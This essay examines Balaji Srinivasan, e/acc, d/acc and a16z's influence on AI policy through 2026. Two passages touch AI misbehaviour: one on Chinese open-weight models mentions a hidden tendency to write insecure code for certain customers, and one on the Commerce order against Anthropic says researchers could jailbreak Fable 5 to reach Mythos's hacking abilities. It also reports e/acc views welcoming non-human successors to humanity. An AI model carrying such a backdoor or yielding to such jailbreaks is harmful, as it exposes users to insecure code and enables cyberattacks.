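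The e/acc founders feel no special loyalty to biology and don't think humans are essential. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) contrast their view with transhumanism, the project of improving human beings through technology, which they consider too attached to the human form. They say intelligence will have to move into something non-biological to reach the stars.

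Srinivasan expects politics to divide between "Uncle Ted", after Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who wanted to go back to nature, and "Uncle Fred", after Friedrich Nietzsche. He puts transhumanism and acceleration together on Uncle Fred's side, so he and e/acc are allies on that question. But he wants people to become more capable, while Verdon would accept successors who aren't people.

How bad Verdon's view is depends on whether he expects AI to kill off humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* that Verdon supports actions that Verdon himself thinks would probably kill everyone, and that he considers this a good outcome. Mowshowitz adds that only about 15% of people who use the e/acc label agree with this position. A defender quoted in the comments replies that Verdon expects markets to keep AI friendly, because killing off humanity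 would destroy value. On this account, Verdon would be glad for AI to survive if an asteroid wiped out humanity, but he doesn't want humanity to die out.

Srinivasan is mostly making a claim about the facts, while e/acc is making a claim about what has value, so for now both could be right. The two positions would conflict if an AI could run its own power plants and no longer needed anyone. Srinivasan allows that this might happen eventually, but he doesn't say whose side he would take.

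Labenz thought the partnership between humans and AI might be short. For a while, a human and a computer together played better chess than either alone, but now the human only makes the play worse. He cited a Google DeepMind study of difficult medical cases in which the AI alone made better diagnoses than doctors using the AI. Srinivasan answered that somebody still has to type the prompt, and that a user with a better vocabulary gets better answers. That was a fair reply in 2023, because AI agents tended to get stuck. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the prompt is a small part of the work.

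In 2026 he gave people a different job, checking AI's work. In an a16z episode that April, he told Torenberg that AI makes things easier to produce but harder to verify. AI therefore works as a shortcut only for experts, who can spot a bad answer. It turns everyone into a chief executive who assigns work and has to judge the results. He also says physical tasks are easier to automate than digital ones, perhaps because anyone can see whether a robot has moved a box. This view is awkward for his argument against an AI takeover, which depends on a shortage of capable robots.

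This argument for keeping humans involved is stronger than the one about typing. It's weakest where software can do the checking, as with a formal mathematical proof.

Synthetic content is already breaking hiring, journalism and online communication, according to a later a16z episode. Srinivasan would use cryptographic signatures and blockchain records to rebuild trust in what strangers send each other. A signature on a photograph proves who vouched for it and when, but a liar can sign a fake, so people still have to know whom to believe. That may be why he also expects companies to move towards the "trusted tribe" model of the Chinese internet, where people deal mainly with those they already trust. This fits poorly with his wish for a global internet open to everybody.

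### Buterin's alternative

Buterin's d/acc is a form of techno-optimism that favors decentralization without trying to speed everything up. The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. Buterin thinks technology has enormous benefits and that even a decade of delay would do great harm, but that "not just magnitude but also direction matters" and that pursuing profit alone won't lead in the right direction. He would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, especially those that don't need a powerful central authority. One example is the zero-knowledge proof, which can show that you are a citizen of a country without revealing your identity.

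Srinivasan also likes zero-knowledge proofs, and told Labenz that researchers could use them to study medical records without seeing anyone's data. He and Buterin would fund many of the same projects, but they disagree about what to do about dangerous projects. By January 2025 Buterin was writing that "we also have to slow down the bad", which would mean "powerful regulations", according to Bitcoinist. Srinivasan doesn't trust any existing government to write them.

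d/acc has problems of its own. Nielsen points out that most technologies can both help and harm, since even a vaccine can cost lives if one country withholds it from another. He also asks who will pay for defensive technology, because the makers of the COVID vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. And if some cheap, easily made technology could wreck civilization, he doubts that better defenses would be enough.

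a16z gives Buterin a platform too. In April 2026 it published a debate between him and Verdon, a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), on whether anyone can or should steer AI. The firm evidently doesn't require its podcast guests to agree with it, which is worth remembering when counting Srinivasan's appearances.

### A Chinese model on an American computer

Should US law let an American startup build its product on an open-weight model from a Chinese company, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, if that model is the best it can find?

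Srinivasan's principles suggest that he would let people use open models from any country, including China. He wants "freedom to compute with open source AI and no compute limits", says the spread of models is good, and attributes the wish to ban TikTok to US tech, which he distinguishes from the internet he favors. The e/acc founders would probably agree, since their argument from physics applies equally to models from any country. Buterin would presumably ask what the model makes easier, because one that helps people design pathogens is equally dangerous wherever it is made. All three positions are inferred from statements on other subjects.

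The question is hardest for a16z. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Andreessen called it "a profound gift to the world" and, two days later, "AI's Sputnik moment". Both descriptions had merit. Casado said later that year that startups building on open models were probably using Chinese ones about 80% of the time, so banning Chinese models would hurt the kind of company a16z invests in. But every startup that builds on one makes it a little less likely that America leads. Better open models from American companies could resolve the conflict, but until they exist, the firm has to choose between supporting startups' use of Chinese models and protecting America's lead.

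The risks depend on how the startup uses the model. If it sends its data to a server in China, the Chinese government may be able to read it. If it downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers, no data has to leave them. The model may still repeat the Chinese government's line on Tiananmen Square, but users can retrain it, as the search company Perplexity did with R1 in February 2025. Hidden behavior, such as a tendency to write insecure code for certain customers, would be much harder to find.

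Srinivasan's own ideas raise problems for his yes. If every AI carries the values of the civilization that built it, the startup is importing another civilization's values. In the July 2025 conversation, one speaker, probably Srinivasan, said that China had justified its internet censorship as a digital border, and that drones had made this "more than simply a metaphor". An American official could use the same reasoning to keep Chinese models out.

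That reasoning is persuasive for a company that makes drones for the Pentagon, because one hidden flaw could get people killed. It's much less persuasive for the startup in Ohio, which can run the model on its own machines, test its output and switch to another model if something looks wrong.

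## How far he has influenced AI policy

Srinivasan has had very little influence on AI policy, at least in the United States. Someone can influence policy by holding an office that makes it, paying for election campaigns, lobbying lawmakers, or making an argument that officials adopt and credit to them. Predicting a policy or agreeing with it doesn't count, because thousands of people who had no part in Trump's decision to revoke Biden's 2023 order on AI agreed with it. By the same tests, a16z has had a good deal of influence, along with some large defeats.

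### Lobbying, elections and a White House post

a16z's first big fight over AI was in California. State senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. The firm lobbied against it. Speaking in December 2024, when lawmakers had proposed about 120 federal AI bills and 600 state ones in a year, Casado called SB 1047 the worst of the lot because of its liability rule, according to Fortune (2024). He allowed that "maybe" such a rule was worth having for AI, but said it would break with 30 to 40 years of policy on software.

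Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. It's hard to say how much a16z contributed to the veto, since OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi had also opposed the bill. Newsom also gave a different reason from Casado's, objecting that the bill singled out models for their size and cost and ignored how people used them. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

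Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024. According to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), they said they would support any candidate who backed their "little tech" agenda of policies that favor startups over large companies.

The camp then gained a government post through Sriram Krishnan, a general partner at a16z from 2021 to 2024, who served as the senior White House policy adviser on AI from January 2025 until June 30, 2026. He was one of three officials credited with writing the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encourages open-weight models and the export of American AI. That December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and named Krishnan as the leading figure behind it. Krishnan had left a16z, so these policies weren't the firm's decisions, but they were close to what it had asked for.

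a16z had less success in Congress, where it wanted a federal law that would stop states from writing their own rules for AI development. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. In December the firm published its own proposal, which would let states punish harmful uses of AI but leave the rules for building models to Congress. It would also require developers to publish basic facts about their models.

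The largest sums have gone into elections. In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. Lonsdale was another backer. The committee said it raised $125 million that year. Its first public target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, but in a weakened version that suits the committee's donors. Spending on this scale can also scare legislators who never become targets, so counting races won and lost would miss part of its effect.

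Some critics thought the camp had taken over federal AI policy. When Trump was considering his order against state laws, Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* described that policy as "in the hands of accelerationists". The description was fair in 2025 but poor by June 2026, and it was fair only if "accelerationists" means investors who dislike regulation, not followers of Verdon, who held no post.

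### Srinivasan's record in Washington

Srinivasan has never held a government post. The nearest he came was the FDA job in 2017, which had nothing to do with AI.

He is also badly placed to gain influence through political donations. The US government listed him in 2023 among people who had renounced their citizenship, and he now calls himself a citizen of Singapore. American law bars foreign citizens from donating to election campaigns unless they are permanent residents. No record has turned up of him donating to Leading the Future or testifying to Congress about AI.

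In 2014 Srinivasan helped found Coin Center, a nonprofit that researches cryptocurrency policy and advocates on it in Washington, and he sits on its board. He hasn't done anything similar for AI.

If officials took a phrase from Srinivasan's arguments, it was most likely "software FDA", because they often talked about an "FDA for AI" in 2026. Krishnan used those words as he left the White House, promising that there would not be one under Trump. But the comparison is older than Srinivasan's use of it in 2023. The lawyer Andrew Tutt supported the idea in a 2017 article, "An FDA for Algorithms". No official is known to have credited Srinivasan with the comparison.

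He could still have influenced policy indirectly, through friends such as Andreessen and Horowitz who do have access to officials. His regular appearances on the a16z podcast give him the chance. But it is hard to find a policy that came from him. The firm already supported revoking Biden's order and protecting open models, as did many others. Where he disagrees with a16z, Washington has followed the firm. Krishnan called AI development "an existential race with China" and wanted American AI to spread around the world. Srinivasan's hope for a global network that answers to neither government had no visible place in the Action Plan.

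### Malaysia and Kazakhstan

Srinivasan has had more success with foreign governments, though not at first. In July 2026 Malaysia closed the Network School over alleged administrative violations, soon after accusations that the school was hosting Israelis, whom Malaysia doesn't allow into the country. The school had enrolled several hundred people by then, but it had no means of resisting the closure.

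Within weeks, Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development signed a memorandum with the Network School covering AI, innovation, technology startups and training, as Astana TV's *Қазақстанда Network School алғашқы кампусын ашу жоспарлануда* (2026) reported on July 22. The five-year agreement allows for a new campus and an annual Network State conference. The ministry said the agreement would be the basis for "joint projects" and would help make Kazakhstan a regional center for AI.

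On July 27 Srinivasan met Kazakhstan's prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov. They discussed a "Network City" in the Burabai area, to be funded entirely by private investors, with courses, startup offices, hackathons and conferences (Kemelova, 2026, *Kazakhstan Advances Regional AI Ambitions Through New Technology Hub*). In November he met President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who welcomed the Network School's launch in Astana and thanked him for investing in the city's AI film festival (Kemelova, 2026, *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch*).

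Srinivasan's access to Kazakhstan's president is the strongest evidence that any government takes him seriously on AI, but so far he has only influenced where the country puts a campus. Kazakhstan created its AI ministry and passed an AI law in 2025, before he arrived, and neither of his meetings with the government is reported to have covered how it should regulate models. He is also one of many partners, and the government already had a startup hub, an AI center and plans for a cluster of data centers.

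Kazakhstan has also not joined the decentralized sphere that Srinivasan expects to compete with America and China. It has signed up to both the American-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization because it needs technology from both countries, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. A small campus with rich members and no army is easy to add to that policy, and Kazakhstan could close it just as easily if it became an embarrassment, as it did in Malaysia.

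### The order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it gave any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which customers were American, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Fable was Mythos with restrictions added, and an American company had told officials that researchers could bypass them to reach the hacking abilities underneath. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces both sides of the argument that followed. When Anthropic announced the shutdown, it said the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. David Sacks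 answered that the government considered the jailbreak serious and had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive had refused.

The letter's legal basis was new. It treated letting foreigners use software over the internet as an export, although Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that it was not, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The letter also restricted users in every country, including Canada, under a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

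The restrictions ended after 18 days. On June 26 Commerce let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) attributes the change to a Commerce review of the security concerns.

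This order should have been easy to oppose for people who had spent three years warning that Washington would stifle AI. It took a product off the market, whereas Biden's order had asked developers to report their safety tests. Yet Andreessen reportedly approved. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, complained that Andreessen had treated Biden's reporting rule as an existential threat but considered the new controls "based", internet slang for admirably bold. Ball suggested that Andreessen didn't mind because the target was a company he disliked and had failed to invest in early.

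Ball was angry when he gave this account of a rival's opinion. Andreessen also wrote a long post setting out the cases for and against AI regulation in exaggerated terms. Coinlive identifies it as satire, so neither half is reliable evidence of his view. Still, Ball had asked him directly whether he supported export controls on models, and evidently didn't get a plain answer.

No comment from Srinivasan, Casado or Verdon on the order has turned up. As a citizen of Singapore, Srinivasan had a personal reason to object, since the letter shut out people like him. Krishnan, then in his last weeks at the White House, pointed people to Sacks's defense of it.

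Others who dislike AI regulation did object. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had long criticized Anthropic for inviting regulation, but they condemned the "escalation of government intervention", as R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) reports. Thierer warned separately against letting a desire for payback shape opinions of the order.

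Techdirt is harsher, concluding that Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump for access and power and that protecting AI was a pretext. The order doesn't prove this, since the two may have believed what they said in 2024 and misjudged Trump. But it does show that their access gave them less influence than it seemed to, because a former a16z partner was advising the White House on AI and the government still shut down two of the leading models overnight.

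The order partly bears out Srinivasan's forecast. He was right about the power officials would claim. They stretched an old law, without asking Congress, to claim the authority to decide who may use a model. He was also partly right about the "useful idiots". Sacks justified the order by pointing out that Anthropic itself had called Mythos dangerous and asked for regulation. Anthropic had asked for a different kind of regulation, a process set out in law and based on technical facts, but its warnings made the order easier to defend.

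Srinivasan had expected such an order to come from "blue America", but a Republican administration issued it. That weakens his forecast, because the party was part of his explanation. If he had said only that any government will take control of a technology that frightens it, the order would be good evidence for him. The quick retreat also counts against his view that controls only tighten. But the June 30 letter didn't settle whether Commerce had the power, so a later administration could try again.

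Cryptocurrency investors said Fable's shutdown proved that AI should run on networks that no company or state can switch off, and traders bid up the related tokens, according to The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*. Srinivasan might have drawn the same conclusion. The shutdown shows why people would want such a network, but not that anyone can build one that matches Fable, and the rise in token prices is evidence only of what traders hope. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, expected cheaper Chinese models to benefit.

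### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

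Lonsdale had objected to this kind of arrangement a few days earlier. In Austin, he warned that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting could create an oligopoly with too much say over public policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He was arguing against his own financial interest, since he owns shares in Anthropic and said he was proud to own them.

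The accord gives his worry some support. All six companies are giants that can afford auditors. If customers or courts come to expect the same of every company, the cost will fall hardest on startups, which are a16z's main business. But the commitments are voluntary and bind only the companies that made them, so for now OpenAI has a burden that startups don't. a16z also has money on both sides, because it owns shares in OpenAI and SpaceX as well as in hundreds of smaller companies.

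The accord illustrates Srinivasan's argument better than Biden's compute threshold did. It is a modest promise by a few rich companies, with standards to follow. His theory predicts that it will become compulsory and spread to everyone else.

### Is he antidemocratic?

Srinivasan's critics mostly worry about something broader than AI. They think he wants rich technologists to escape democratic government, or to replace it.

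Critics' best evidence is a plan Srinivasan described for San Francisco. Supporters of the technology industry would wear gray shirts and exclude "blues", meaning liberals, from their own districts. The journalist Gil Duran brought the plan to wide attention in The New Republic in 2024. Critics also cite an email that The New York Times published in 2021. Srinivasan had written to Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to replace democracy with rule by a kind of chief executive, after an article linked the technology industry to Yarvin's movement. He suggested that it might be interesting to "sic the Dark Enlightenment audience on a single vulnerable hostile reporter" and expose the reporter's private information. Others object to the network state itself. Lucas Ropek of Gizmodo called it neocolonialist, because wealthy foreigners would buy land and then seek to govern it.

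Srinivasan argues that a network state would be more democratic than an ordinary state. In an election, 51% of voters can impose a government on the other 49%, whereas everyone in a network state has chosen to join and can leave. He calls this "100% democracy". He takes the distinction between leaving and protesting from the economist Albert Hirschman, who called them exit and voice. The Yale law professor Stephen Carter called Srinivasan's 2013 speech on exit "provocative, well-conceived and, in some ways, attractive".

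The answer works well enough for the Network School, where people apply, pay and go home if they don't like it. It works less well as a community grows. Agreeing to join doesn't give members any say when the founder later changes the rules, and the neighbors never agreed to anything. Leaving is also hard for anyone with a house, a job and children at the local school. The answer is no defense of the San Francisco plan, in which the people he wanted to keep out already lived in the city and could vote there.

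Critics have a weaker case when they treat his ideas as the Trump administration's program. In 2023 Trump proposed building "freedom cities" on federal land, which resembles Srinivasan's ideas, but the economist Paul Romer was already promoting new cities with their own rules in 2009. On AI, the administration has tried to win a race between nations and has restricted access to a model by citizenship, while Srinivasan would like citizenship to matter less.
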